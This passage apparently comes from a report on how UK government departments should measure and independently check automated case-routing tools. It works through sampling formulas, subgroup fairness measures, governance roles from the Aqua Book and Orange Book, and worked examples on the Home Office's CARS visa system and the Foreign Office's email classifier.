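3. give each file to an experienced official who did not handle it, along with the written definition of a complex file;
4. have a second official judge some of the files separately, and a third settle any disagreements;
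5. compare the answers with the tool's labels only after that.

Removing the label takes some work because visa officials' standard case notes recorded the routing outcome, so a reviewer who opened the complete file would see it before forming a view.

Having people label cases without seeing the tool's answer is worth the trouble, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 judgements about texts, some with a language model's suggestion in view. People who saw suggestions were no faster, but they adopted them readily and felt more confident. When the researchers scored the model against labels that its own suggestions had influenced, its F1 score for some categories was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from people working unaided. These were crowdworkers doing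 subjective tasks, so trained officials with a clear definition would probably be less suggestible, but not immune. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked figures that an AI system had already extracted from emissions tables, a task with right answers. Those who liked AI least were the most accurate, because they left fewer of its mistakes uncorrected.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a compromise in which reviewers see a suggested label but must select one themselves instead of clicking to approve it. This is better than an approve button and may be all a department can manage if it needs thousands of labels, but for a few hundred files a quarter, hiding the suggestion takes little extra work.

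### How many files to read

A sample gives only an estimate, and the evaluator should report how far off it could be. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen files turns out to be correctly sorted, the 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If the evaluator drew many samples and worked out an interval from each, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true figure. Suppose the reviewers agree with the tool on 328 of 400 files, or 82 per cent. The formula gives a margin of 3.8 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 78 and 86 per cent. If last quarter's figure was 84 per cent, the SRO has no good reason to think the tool has got worse.

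To choose a sample size, the evaluator turns the formula round. For a margin of *e*, the number of files needed is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*². With an expected accuracy of 82 per cent and a margin of three points, that is about 630 files, or 25 days' work for a senior official at the usual target. A margin of one point would need 5,670 files and take most of a year. For a visa tool, 630 files a quarter seems a fair price. It buys an early sight of slow decline, which departments can otherwise take a long time to acknowledge: DWP conceded only after nearly five years that its fraud tool for benefit advances needed retraining, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

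The simple formula is unreliable when the sample is small or nearly every file is right. For Neal's 96 correct files out of 100, the Wilson interval, a more accurate formula, gives a range of about 90 to 98 per cent. If a sample contains no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of files, which is 3 per cent for 100 files.

Estimating recall requires reading more files than estimating accuracy, because only the files that are actually complex count towards it. A random sample of 630 files would contain about 126 of these, and the margin of error on a recall of 80 per cent would be seven percentage points. The problem is much worse for rare events. If one benefit message in a hundred is urgent, a random sample of 630 would include about six urgent ones, too few to estimate recall reliably.

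The evaluator should then sample the flagged and unflagged cases separately and weight the results by the size of each group. The weights are easy to forget. In the visa example, drawing 300 files from each queue would turn up about 160 truly complex files in the complex queue and 17 in the simple one. Without weighting, the tool appears to have found 160 out of 177, or 90 per cent. But the simple queue is more than twice as long, so each complex file found there represents more files. Scaling up to the full queues gives about 1,600 and 400 complex files, which brings recall back to 80 per cent.

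### Comparing groups of applicants

An overall figure can conceal a tool that works well for most applicants and badly for some. Three measures cover most of what an SRO needs to know about a group: the share of its members whom the tool sends to closer scrutiny, the share of its really simple files that the tool wrongly marks complex, and how long its members wait. Here are invented results for three groups of 1,000 applicants:

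| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really complex files | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Sent to closer scrutiny | 170 (17%) | 380 (38%) | 170 (17%) |
| Simple files wrongly marked complex | 90 of 900 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Average wait in days | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.5 |

By the first measure, the tool treats group B much more harshly than the others. By the second, it treats all three alike. By the third, group C does worst, although the tool sorted its files the same way as group A's. The waits in the table are based on the assumption that the Croydon centre handled groups A and B and the Liverpool centre handled group C. When Neal's inspectors visited, Croydon was assessing simple files on day four and complex ones on day nine, while Liverpool was assessing simple files on day six and complex ones on day 15. Group C's problem therefore comes from how work is divided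 between the offices, and changing the tool would not solve it.

A department cannot remove the disagreement by adjusting the tool, because when groups differ in how many complex files they contain, sending an equal share of each to closer scrutiny produces unequal mistakes. Suppose it sends 26 per cent of both group A and group B to the complex queue for closer scrutiny. Group A has only 100 files that are actually complex, so at least 160 of its 900 simple files must go to that queue by mistake. Group B has 400 complex files, so the tool must miss at least 140 of them.

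The rate of wrong routing comes closest to what most people mean by a tool being unfair, but it relies on the reviewers' idea of a complex file. If reviewers find unfamiliar bank statements suspicious and the tool sends those files to scrutiny, the measure will show no error. The share of files sent to scrutiny doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, so a large gap between groups in that share is a reason to examine the definition of a complex file. Group B's 400 complex files might reflect real differences in people's circumstances or years of looking harder at that group.

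The UK government's guidance on transparency records encourages departments to describe a model's performance for subgroups. It gives the fictional example of a school admissions tool whose "demographic parity", which compares how often different groups get a preferred school, must stay above 0.85 for sex and religion, or the council reconfigures the model. Setting a threshold in advance is sensible, but the evaluator also needs to define the ratio precisely. Suppose a tool sends 2 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women to closer scrutiny. Dividing the smaller share by the larger gives 0.5, which is well below the 0.85 threshold. Dividing the shares who stay in the simple queue, 96 and 98 per cent, gives 0.98, which is well above it.

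To measure waiting times, the evaluator should follow everyone who applied in a given week, because an average over finished cases leaves out the people still waiting. The evaluator should also count each file under the label the tool first gave it. Neal's figure of 92 per cent of simple applications decided within 15 working days excludes those that officials re-routed. Including those 529 files lowers the figure to 83 per cent, which better describes what happened to people whose applications the tool had marked simple.

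The system already records queues and waiting times for every applicant, so the evaluator can compare those each month without sampling. Wrong routing takes more work to measure because it requires a sample of files. With 200 files that are in fact simple from each of two groups, the evaluator could not reliably tell error rates of 10 and 15 per cent apart, because the margin on the difference is about 6.5 points. With 700 from each, the margin falls to about 3.5 points, which is small enough to show the gap. Samples of that size cannot be repeated every quarter for many nationalities, so an SRO who wants this comparison should start with the groups that show the largest gaps in scrutiny or waiting.

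### When the department does not hold the data

These measurements are impossible for a characteristic that nobody recorded. In the ten equality impact assessments that Neal's inspectors sampled, the Home Office had used data on applicants' nationality, age, sex and marital status. It held none on religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, or pregnancy and maternity. In some assessments, the department concluded that it could identify no impact on those groups. In others it acknowledged, correctly, that there might be an impact it could not quantify. The public sector equality duty covers these characteristics whether or not a department collects data on them.

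Every report to the SRO should at least list the gap. NIST, the American standards institute, advises organisations to document any risk they will not measure and to justify the omission. The best next step is usually a voluntary survey of a random sample of applicants, with the answers kept from the officials who decide cases. This could supply enough data for an annual comparison. The people with most reason to distrust the department may be the most likely to decline, so the evaluator should report the response rate for each queue.

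A proxy is a recorded fact that tends to go with an unrecorded one, such as place of birth for religion. Proxies are easy to use but usually make a gap look smaller than it is. If a proxy is right for 80 per cent of people in each of two equally large groups, a true gap of ten points will appear as six. A gap found through a proxy therefore deserves attention, but finding none is only weak evidence that no gap exists.

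Evaluators can also test the tool without data on real applicants. They run the same case twice, changing one detail that might signal a protected characteristic, and see whether the tool sends it to a different queue. This method suits tools that read free text, where a name or a turn of phrase could affect the result. It cannot detect harm caused by a legitimate rule. For instance, a rule about recent travel may disproportionately affect women who have just had a baby, even though the tool has no data on pregnancy.

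### The Foreign Office's two figures for one classifier

FCDO's transparency record for its letter sorter, published on 16 December 2025, shows that the source of a figure can matter a great deal. The tool has handled an average of 30,540 emails a month since March 2024. Its senior responsible owner is the Head of the Parliamentary Office, and an outside company, CEOX Services, developed it.

One of the tool's tasks is to put each email in a category that determines whether to forward it to another department, send a standard reply or log it as a case. The record lists an accuracy of 0.7333 for a classifier that does this, built with AI Builder, a Microsoft product for training small models. It later gives about 0.6 for a newer version that uses GPT-4.1, "after old model was found as ~0.34". The record therefore contains two conflicting accuracy figures for the old classifier.

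The 0.73 and the 0.34 very probably describe the same model. Both figures concern what FCDO calls the "Auto Email Category". The replacement has the same name with "Next-Gen" in front, and the record lists it among the current models but doesn't list the AI Builder version. However, FCDO never says that the two figures describe the same model, and "old model" could conceivably mean an earlier attempt with GPT.

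If both scores come from the same model, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. FCDO had 454 training emails for this classifier in November 2025. If the developers had kept back a fifth of them for testing, the margin of error around 0.73 would be about nine percentage points, and 0.34 is far outside it. More likely, the two tests used different material. According to Microsoft's documentation, AI Builder scores a model on a test dataset after each round of training, which is probably where the 0.7333 came from. FCDO had cut its training emails down to the part that indicated the category, and those extracts are much easier to sort than whole emails with greetings, digressions and quoted replies. If someone later tested the classifier on whole emails from the live mailbox, a steep fall in the score would not be surprising. The correspondence or the list of categories might also have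 changed between the tests.

The record omits who found the lower figure, when, on how many emails, how they chose the emails and who judged the right category, so a reader can't decide between these explanations. It is also unclear whether the 0.6 came from the same test, which makes it hard to be sure how much better the new model is. These gaps matter because the tool handles so many emails. If the accuracy of 0.73 had held in live use, the tool would have miscategorised about 8,100 emails a month. At 0.34 the number would have been about 20,200, and at 0.6 it is about 12,200. Because staff review every email, most of these mistakes only waste time, but the tool is mainly meant to save time.

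The weekly automated tests run in a separate test environment and alert CEOX if the automated process hits an error. They would not have caught the problem, because a tool can put two-thirds of emails in the wrong category without hitting an error.

FCDO deserves credit for measuring the old classifier again and publishing an unflattering result. NIST recommends documenting performance before and after deployment, and FCDO may have done so here without labelling the figures. The perfect accuracy score of 1 for the new model that judges the nature of an email is harder to use. It comes from user acceptance testing, a trial by staff before release, and FCDO does not say how many emails the trial included. If there were 20, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. FCDO gives no figure for the model that assigns themes.

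The record also lacks a comparison with the staff who used to do the sorting. The Independent reported that a similar email tool at the Treasury was around 70 per cent accurate, which officials described as "as good or better than existing processes". Sorting letters is partly a matter of opinion, so 0.6 might be close to what one experienced member of the correspondence team would score when checked against another, or far below it.

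Average accuracy does not show which of the tool's mistakes are most serious. The model that decides whether an email needs a response had an accuracy of 0.9 in the same kind of pre-release trial. If it wrongly decides that no response is needed and the reviewer agrees too quickly, the writer hears nothing. Microsoft's content filter also blocks some text as offensive or too sensitive, and the tool then classes the email as offensive until someone looks at it. A person describing violence against a relative abroad could plausibly trigger that filter. The model that extracts senders' names and addresses has a recall of 0.66. FCDO added uncommon names to the model's training data, which should help, but it does not report whether the model still misses some kinds of name more often than others.

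The project team that monitors the tool could answer most of these questions with a modest quarterly check. It could draw 300 emails at random, hide the tool's labels and have experienced correspondence staff categorise them. At two minutes an email, this would take ten hours and measure the tool's accuracy to within six percentage points. Staff could also check a further 100 emails that the tool marked as offensive or needing no response, to see how often it wrongly sets aside one that deserved an answer.

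## Who inside the department should monitor, and who should check the monitoring

The Foreign Office's project team could run that quarterly check in a few days, but it would be judging its own project. If the team picked easy emails or scored doubtful cases in the tool's favour, probably nobody else would notice. A department therefore needs someone to measure how the tool performs and someone else to check whether the measurements are sound.

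### Where each candidate sits in the three lines

*The Orange Book*, the UK Government's guide to risk management, divides the people who control an organisation's risks into three lines. The first line does the work and owns the risks that come with it. The second line consists of specialists who set standards and who monitor and support the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the other two do their jobs.

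The UK Government's *Audit and Risk Assurance Committee Handbook* (2025) describes the second line as separate from the people responsible for delivery but "not independent of the organisation's management chain". For example, a head of data ethics who has never worked on the visa tool may still report to the same director general as its SRO.

Some candidates are hard to place by job title. If the digital team maintains the tool, it belongs to the first line, even though its members are specialists, because it would be checking its own work. A supplier that runs the software does first-line work under contract. Departmental analysts who tune the routing rules are in the first line, while those who measure the results from a central unit are in the second. In a small department, the same person may do both.

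The SRO owns the tool's risks, so it makes sense to treat the SRO as the head of the first line. The audit and risk assurance committee, a group of outsiders who advise the department's board, is not in any line. The Orange Book also leaves external bodies such as inspectorates out of the lines, although the handbook puts some of them in the third.

Organisations adapt the three lines model freely, and the number of lines matters less than whether the person checking a figure works for someone it could embarrass. According to *Unpicking the three lines*, by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, Unilever has local audit teams as a third line and a corporate audit team as a fourth.

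### Four tests for a checker

A good checker can open the original cases, has the skill to judge the tool, does not depend on the SRO, and can get the tool changed or stopped. The ratings below are judgements about a typical department, and individual departments may do better or worse.

| Candidate | Line | Access to raw cases | Technical skill | Independence from the SRO | Power over the tool |
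|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational managers | First | Full | Know the cases, rarely the statistics | Low | Can change how staff use it |
| Digital team | First | Data, but not always whole files | High | Low | Can switch it off if the SRO agrees |
| Supplier | First, under contract | Whatever the contract allows | High | Low | Can change the software if asked |
| Departmental analysts | First or second | Good | High | Depends on their manager | Advice only |
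| Ethics or AI board | Second | Usually summaries | Mixed | Moderate | Often strong before launch, weaker after |
| Data protection officer | Second | Good for personal data | Mainly legal | High | Advice, up to the highest level |
| Internal audit | Third | Wide, on request | Mixed | High | Recommendations |
| Audit and risk committee | None | Reports only | Varies | High | Can demand answers and advise the board |

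No candidate passes all four tests, mainly because the people who run a tool have access to it and power over it, but also a stake in its success. Someone who can open any file and turn the tool off the same day is almost certainly the SRO or a person who works for the SRO. People distant enough to be independent have to ask for the files and then persuade somebody else to act.

Departmental analysts are usually the best choice of evaluator. Their weakness is reporting to the senior responsible owner (SRO), which a department can easily fix by having them report to its head of analysis instead. They still need a written right of access to the raw records, or the digital team may send them only a tidy summary.

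The supplier may understand the software best, but it is the least suitable choice to monitor it, because it has a contract to protect and often knows far more than its customer. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, notes this imbalance between technology companies and the government's digital leaders, and recommends having someone with the skills to "cut through the 'hype'". The supplier's test results are useful evidence, but someone in the department should be able to reproduce them.

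Boards mostly see what other people choose to put in board papers. DWP's AI security policy makes a board called the Digital Design Authority responsible for approving AI tools. Approval is a real power, but the board uses most of it before the tool has sorted any live cases, and a board that approved a tool may be slow to admit that it should not have. An ethics committee has a narrower task. Under the UK government's AI governance guidance, it usually includes lawyers, community members and people from other organisations, who may notice a harm that analysts never thought to measure.

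It also matters who convenes such a committee. The College of Policing strongly encourages police forces to use ethics committees with an independent chair for high-risk AI. It wants the police and crime commissioner's office, which is outside the force, to convene and manage them. A departmental committee would have much less freedom if the SRO picked its chair.

UK data protection law gives the data protection officer unusual protection. The officer must report to the highest level of management, and the organisation may not dismiss them for doing the job. But the role is about personal data, so it may not cover a problem such as applicants waiting longer because the Liverpool office is slower than the Croydon one.

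Internal audit is the strongest independent candidate inside government, though it can spend little time on any one tool. The Government Internal Audit Agency's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) lists 15 of the 17 main departments as clients, including the Home Office and DWP but not the Foreign Office. The agency completed 1,280 audits that year for those departments and about 130 smaller bodies, an average of about nine per client. Large departments presumably get more, but auditors still have to weigh a routing tool against payroll, contracts and fraud when they decide what to audit.

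The agency also gets most of its income from fees paid by the departments it audits, and it asks them to rate its work. It aims for at least 80 per cent of responses to give a score of eight or more out of ten, and in 2025–26 it reached 75.5 per cent. Low scores are a poor measure of an audit's quality when it found something unwelcome, because the department may be reacting to the finding. There are safeguards against the pressure to please departments. The audit and risk committee, not the SRO, approves the audit plan and budget, and the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors assessed the agency that year and gave it the highest grade available to an auditor with many clients.

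The audit and risk committee is much further from the cases, but under the handbook it should be able to require any member of the organisation to report on the risks in their area, and it should commission a review where it finds a serious gap. It has at least three members, none of whom runs any part of the department. It can also buy specialist advice or co-opt an expert for up to a year. It cannot make decisions for the department, and it might meet only four times a year, with the accounts, fraud and much else on its agenda.

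The National Audit Office's guide for these committees includes correspondence triage and choosing which cases need further checks among its examples of government AI. Most of its suggested questions are about adopting and expanding AI, although one is whether the department has measures to keep systems "safe and effective over time". For a tool already in use, a committee should ask more specifically who outside the SRO's team last recalculated the tool's monitoring figures, and what they got.

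### The Aqua Book and the West Coast franchise

The government already has a rule against analysts being the only people to check their own work. The rule came out of a failure at the Department for Transport, which in October 2012 cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast main line after discovering mistakes in how its officials had assessed the bids. The government asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's permanent secretary, to review how departments checked their analytical models. A working group set up after the review produced *The Aqua Book*, the UK Government's guide to quality in analysis, first published in 2015. In the foreword, Macpherson said the review had looked at accountability and culture as well as checking. A department with competent modellers can still make a bad decision if nobody feels responsible for questioning them.

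The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), defines four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis, agrees the approach and accepts the result.
- The analyst designs the work, carries it out and does the first checks.
- The assurer reviews those checks, adds more if necessary and reports any errors.
- The approver scrutinises the work of the analyst and the assurer and confirms that the checking was adequate.

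One person can hold several of these roles on a quick job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The book states this rule with "shall", which it reserves for mandatory requirements.

A monthly report on a routing tool is a piece of analysis, so the rule should apply to the monitoring as well as to the tool. The SRO is the commissioner and the evaluator is the analyst. Many departments will not have appointed an assurer, because they think of monitoring as a check and forget that someone must also review the monitoring.

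The approver cannot fill that gap. According to Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance for government analysts, the approver usually leads the analyst's team. The Aqua Book also allows the approver to be called the "senior responsible officer". If the SRO both commissions the monitoring and approves it, the assurer may be the only person with no stake in a good result.

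The assurer could come from inside or outside the department. HMRC, the tax authority, has a small team that independently reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its most important models. Other options in the Aqua Book are academics, contractors, another department and the Government Actuary's Department, which reviews models across the public sector. A swap between departments seems particularly promising for routing tools. Home Office analysts could check DWP's monitoring while DWP's analysts checked theirs, which would provide skill and independence at little cost, but each department would need a lawful way to show the other its case files.

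The 2025 edition also covers AI, which it usually classes as a "black box", meaning a model whose workings people cannot see or easily understand. Analysts should test such a model on data they did not use to build it. They should also consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, and decide in advance what would trigger retraining and who would do it. The approver's duties may include making sure the commissioner gets regular reports on whether the model still behaves as expected.

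All analysis must also be documented, and the documentation should include the checks the analysts performed. With a proper record, the Foreign Office could have explained why one classifier seemed to have accuracy scores of both 0.73 and 0.34.

The Aqua Book is an imperfect fit for routing tools because it mostly deals with analysis that someone commissions, receives and signs off, whereas a routing tool may run for years. The book calls for continuing review but does not set a minimum frequency. It also gives the assurer no power to stop anything. An assurer who finds errors in the monitoring reports them to the analyst and tells the approver whether the work is sound. A department should therefore also give the assurer the right to go directly to the audit and risk committee.

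### How to check an evaluator

The simplest method is to redo part of the evaluator's work from the raw records. Suppose that after the SRO restores the old cost limit in the dental nurse's case, the evaluator reports that junior officials re-routed 8 per cent of simple files in June. The checker gets the routing log from the digital team, not the evaluator's spreadsheet, and calculates 13 per cent. The evaluator had left out files that officials re-routed after the first week, honestly regarding them as a different kind of correction, but this kept the figure below the agreed 10 per cent trigger for a review. The checker should also have different officials re-judge some of the evaluator's sample blind, to test the judgements as well as the arithmetic.

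Raw records can reveal problems that don't appear in a summary. The Government Internal Audit Agency describes a fraud investigation into an official who processed applications for a government body. Investigators reviewed the applications and found that 78 per cent had not followed standard procedures. The official had also processed applications within minutes that should have taken much longer. A monthly count of completed applications would probably have made the official look efficient.

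Some evidence is not in the records. When the agency audited inspections of imported timber, its auditors visited ports and watched the contractors' inspectors work. A checker who spent a day at a visa centre might see, as Neal's inspectors did, staff ignoring the tool's labels, which would not show up in the routing log.

A checker can also plant known errors and see how many the evaluator finds. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero uses a deliberately sabotaged model to teach quality assurance, according to the Government Analysis Function, and the same idea would work as a test. The checker could put 20 altered files into a copy of the evaluator's sample, some with a mistyped income and others with the wrong queue recorded. The test must never involve live applications, and somebody outside the evaluator's team should hold the list of altered files.

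If the evaluator finds 14 of the 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 70 per cent. If they also found 35 real errors, the true number might be about 50, because 35 is 70 per cent of 50. But with only 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. Planted errors also tend to be ones somebody thought of, so the evaluator may do worse on real ones.

In a third method, which needs no planted errors, two reviewers examine the same files separately, and the checker counts the errors both found to estimate the total number of errors. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

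Suppose reviewer A finds 40 routing errors and reviewer B finds 50 in the same files, with 32 errors on both lists. B found 32 of A's 40 errors, or 80 per cent. If B is equally good at finding all the other errors, then B's 50 are 80 per cent of the total. The estimate is therefore:

40 × 50 ÷ 32 = 62.5

Together the reviewers found 40 + 50 − 32 = 58 different errors, so there are probably four or five more that neither found. Allowing only for chance, the true total could be as high as about 68.

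This calculation assumes that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A finds it, which is rarely true in practice. Some errors are obvious to everyone, and others are hard to see for anyone with the same training. Suppose the files contain another 30 errors that involve bank statements in a format neither reviewer understands. Neither list changes, so the estimate is still 62.5 even though the true total is more than 90. The reviewers seem to have found 93 per cent of the errors when they have found about 63 per cent. Errors that both reviewers tend to miss therefore make the estimate too low, so it is safer to treat 62.5 as a minimum.

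The reviewers should be as different as possible, because two officials from the same office who learned from the same manager will often agree, and their agreement will prove little. A better pair might be a visa official and an immigration lawyer, or officials from two centres. They must not see each other's notes, because that would artificially increase the overlap. The checker also has to confirm that each finding is an error. If five of the findings that only B made turn out to be false alarms, the estimate drops to 40 × 45 ÷ 32, or about 56.

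Finally, the checker can collect every warning from the past year, including evaluators' reports, audit recommendations, complaints and emails from staff, and find out who received each one and what that person did. If an analyst raised 12 concerns, nine reached the SRO and only two led to a change, the department's problem is how it responds to warnings, not a lack of monitoring. The checker can also take each known failure and find out whether the monitoring picked it up first.

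After the Department for Education made an error in calculating schools' funding for 2024–25, it investigated why its own quality checks had missed the mistake, then commissioned and published an independent review. A department should look for weaknesses in its checks without waiting for a failure. Tracing a dozen warnings is a good place for an audit and risk committee to start, because it takes a few days and requires no statistics.

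### When the checker is software

The prison service in England and Wales already uses software to judge its staff's work. Prison officers who act as key workers hold regular sessions with prisoners to support their rehabilitation, and write a case note after each one. The Ministry of Justice's *Key Work quality assurance automation*, a public record from September 2025, describes a tool that scores these notes from 0 (no evidence of a session) to 4 (evidence of a good one). The tool doesn't route anything, but it does the kind of checking a department might want from an automated evaluator.

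The software's main advantage is that it can score about 80,000 notes a month. A national team used to read between 2,000 and 4,000, which was enough for a reliable annual score for each prison but not a monthly one. The larger volume lets a governor see a decline much sooner.

Reading every note removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling, but it doesn't remove consistent mistakes. The developers trained the model on 18,233 notes that the national team had already scored, although the ministry describes that manual scoring as subjective and prone to human error. They also tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and preferred their own, partly because it agreed more often with the earlier human scores. That test favours a model that copies the team's habits, good and bad. If the team tended to favour long notes, the model could easily have learned to score them higher too, especially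 since note length is one of its inputs.

The Ministry of Justice has put several sensible checks on the software. Each month the national team reviews a random sample of notes. It also looks at notes from one or two prisons, mainly those where scores have changed suddenly, in case staff are copying notes that previously scored well. Prisons can challenge a score and have a person review it. Every 18 months there is a formal review, which includes deciding whether to retire the model.

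These checks should catch a sudden fault, but they are much less likely to catch an error that the model learned from its training scores. The team that supplied those scores also reviews the monthly sample, so it may agree with the model because both are wrong in the same way. Challenges from prisons won't make up for this, because prisons have good reason to dispute low scores but very little reason to dispute generous ones.

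The tool's SRO is the ministry's Chief Data Scientist, and data scientists run the model each month. This arrangement gives the tool an owner who should understand how it works, which many routing tools lack, and separates the people reviewing the notes from those running the software, much as the Aqua Book requires. It still lacks a reviewer whose judgement did not shape the model. Once a year, the ministry could ask experienced officers from outside the national team to score 300 notes without seeing the model's answers. They should also sit in on a few sessions, because a skilful writer can produce a good note about a poor conversation.

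The stakes are modest for now because the ministry makes no operational decisions directly from the scores. A department that used software to check a visa tool would need to be more careful. A language model could reread every application and flag those that seem to be in the wrong queue, which would be too much work for any human team. But it would help only if it made different mistakes from the routing tool. If the Foreign Office used one OpenAI model to check the themes that another had assigned, both might misread the same emails, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the themes were accurate.

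The department should therefore choose a checker that works differently from the tool and preferably comes from a different supplier. People should then review a random sample of the cases where the two agree, as well as those where they disagree. Most disagreements contain an error, but reviewing only those would miss the mistakes that the tool and the checker share.

The Government Internal Audit Agency now requires its staff to use an AI tool for the first drafts of their reports. Using AI to draft is less risky than using it to make judgements, but a manager should still compare some of the drafts with the auditors' notes.

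### When checking costs more than it is worth

An SRO could reasonably object that all this is too much for a tool that sorts letters, and government guidance partly supports this. The Aqua Book says the effort spent on checking should depend on the risk and complexity of the analysis. The handbook tells audit and risk committees to point out risks that the department controls too tightly, because the resources could be better used elsewhere. The UK government's AI governance guidance accepts that some programmes are too low-risk to need an ethics committee. The Government Internal Audit Agency is also trying out a simpler standard audit for smaller public bodies.

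The staff time needed depends heavily on the kind of check. The quarterly check on the Foreign Office's letter sorter would take about 13 hours, and having someone from another team re-judge 100 of the emails would add a little over three. A two-hour committee meeting of ten people to discuss the tool would take 20 hours, more than both checks together, without anyone reading the emails. Departments that want to save money should hold fewer meetings before they reduce the number of emails they check.

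For a visa tool, re-judging 60 of the 630 files in the quarterly sample would take less than three days. Recalculating the main figures and tracing old warnings might add a week, which is modest compared with the 25 days the sample itself takes.

A better argument against extra layers is that they can make everyone less careful. The evaluator may relax because an assurer will review the report, the assurer may trust the evaluator, and internal audit may accept the report because both have signed it. The Orange Book recommends careful coordination to avoid duplicated effort. A department could do this by giving each checker a different task and requiring them to record which cases or figures they examined themselves.

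For tools that route letters, it would be proportionate to have an evaluator on the project team and an analyst from another team who repeats part of the evaluator's work once a year. For tools that route visa and benefit cases, the evaluator should report to the head of analysis, and an assurer from outside the SRO's command should repeat a sample of the evaluator's work every quarter. Internal audit should examine the whole process every year or two and send its findings to the audit and risk committee.

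Some departments will say that even a few weeks of checking a year would use up the savings that justified the tool. The National Audit Office has found that the large savings promised from AI have not yet appeared in practice, partly because a few minutes saved on each of many tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time. If checking would cancel out what a visa tool saves, the department should reconsider the tool before it gives up the checks.

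## What an outside inspection found in the Home Office's visa routing system

Over a few weeks in the winter of 2022–23, the chief inspector's staff examined the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), the Home Office's tool for sorting visa applications. They read applications that CARS had sorted, talked to the officials who used it and reviewed the paperwork behind its rules. They concluded that CARS generally sent work to the right grade of official, but that the department's own checks on the rules and the people applying them were much less reliable.

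### From traffic lights to complexity ratings

The Home Office introduced its first automated system for sorting visa applications, the Streaming Tool, in 2015. It used risk data, including nationality, to rate each application red, amber or green for the official who would decide it. Equality law usually forbids officials to discriminate directly by nationality, but a ministerial authorisation permitted it, so some nationalities could be scrutinised more closely.

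ICIBI's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* examined visitor and settlement visas in 2017. According to Neal, the chief inspector feared that the tool might end up making the decisions and warned that the department's quality checks ignored confirmation bias. An official who sees a red rating may look for reasons to refuse, and a reviewer who sees the same rating may find those reasons convincing. One manager later told Neal's inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue".

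In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaigning charity, and the digital rights group Foxglove challenged the tool in court. They argued that it discriminated unlawfully by race and that its feedback loops could lead to more discriminatory decisions. The Home Office dropped the tool in the first week of August, before the case was heard. According to ITPro's *Home Office to ditch controversial immigration AI tool*, Priti Patel, then Home Secretary, promised a redesign that would consider "issues around unconscious bias and the use of nationality". Because no court ruled on whether the tool was lawful, the designers of its replacement had no judgment to work from.

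The replacement began as the four tests that clerks applied to applications like the dental nurse's, none of which used nationality. Less than fifteen months later, in October 2021, a revised policy brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, under a new ministerial authorisation, and CARS followed in November. The court case had made managers much more careful about equality law, and one described the new process to inspectors as "legally bulletproof".

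### How CARS sorts an application

The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023) describes the version that visitor visa staff had to use from 25 April 2023. CARS works through three steps and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

1. It compares the application with the risk profiles, and with a table of details such as phone numbers that have appeared in fraudulent applications. A match makes the file complex.
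2. It looks for a single strong sign in either direction. Answering yes to a question about criminality makes the file complex, while a pattern of visits to the UK that complied with immigration law can make it non-complex.
3. It counts how many of nine weaker signs the applicant has. Three are enough for the simple queue, but at least one must be something officials can verify from objective evidence or government records.

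Everyone else goes to the complex queue. For example, the dental nurse's file would go there if she had four of the nine signs but all four depended on papers that she or her employer supplied, because none of those signs is easily verified.

The complex queue therefore mixes people sent there because they match a risk profile with people sent there because the tool couldn't tell how complex their case was. CARS gives the two groups separate codes, so an evaluator can and should report their waiting times and refusals separately. A high refusal rate among people who match a risk profile doesn't show whether people like the nurse belong in the queue.

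A risk profile is a combination of details that the department has linked to abuse. One example in the guidance covers first-time travellers of a listed nationality who live in their own country and work for a particular employer. Intelligence staff had found that such applicants were submitting forged bank statements. A profile can single out a nationality only if the ministerial authorisation covers that nationality. Nationalities qualify for the list based on statistics about asylum claims and refusals for deception. Officials told Neal's inspectors that they refreshed the list twice a year, but the last two refreshes before the inspection were nearly nine months apart.

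Of the 42 profiles active at the end of 2022, 41 sent people to the complex queue. These covered 21 nationalities, and none relied on nationality alone. The remaining profile sent people of four low-risk nationalities straight to the simple queue. The Home Office objected that this was a direct routing rule, not a profile.

Most profiles were very specific, but some were broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular application centre, because about 6 per cent of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. All future applicants who matched it could expect a longer wait, even though most earlier ones had not claimed asylum. The inspectors also couldn't see how the profile would help, since it didn't trigger any check that might identify which applicants would claim asylum.

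The Home Office replied that sending a file to a higher grade "is additional scrutiny". That is a fair defence of the profile, but it is hard to reconcile with the department's usual position that CARS only routes files.

Profiles based on places had a more basic problem, because CARS looked for key words in what applicants had typed. One profile was meant to catch anyone born in a region of tens of thousands of square kilometres. The inspectors doubted that staff had entered every place name in the region, let alone every English spelling of each one. Two people from the same village could end up in different queues because they spelled its name differently.

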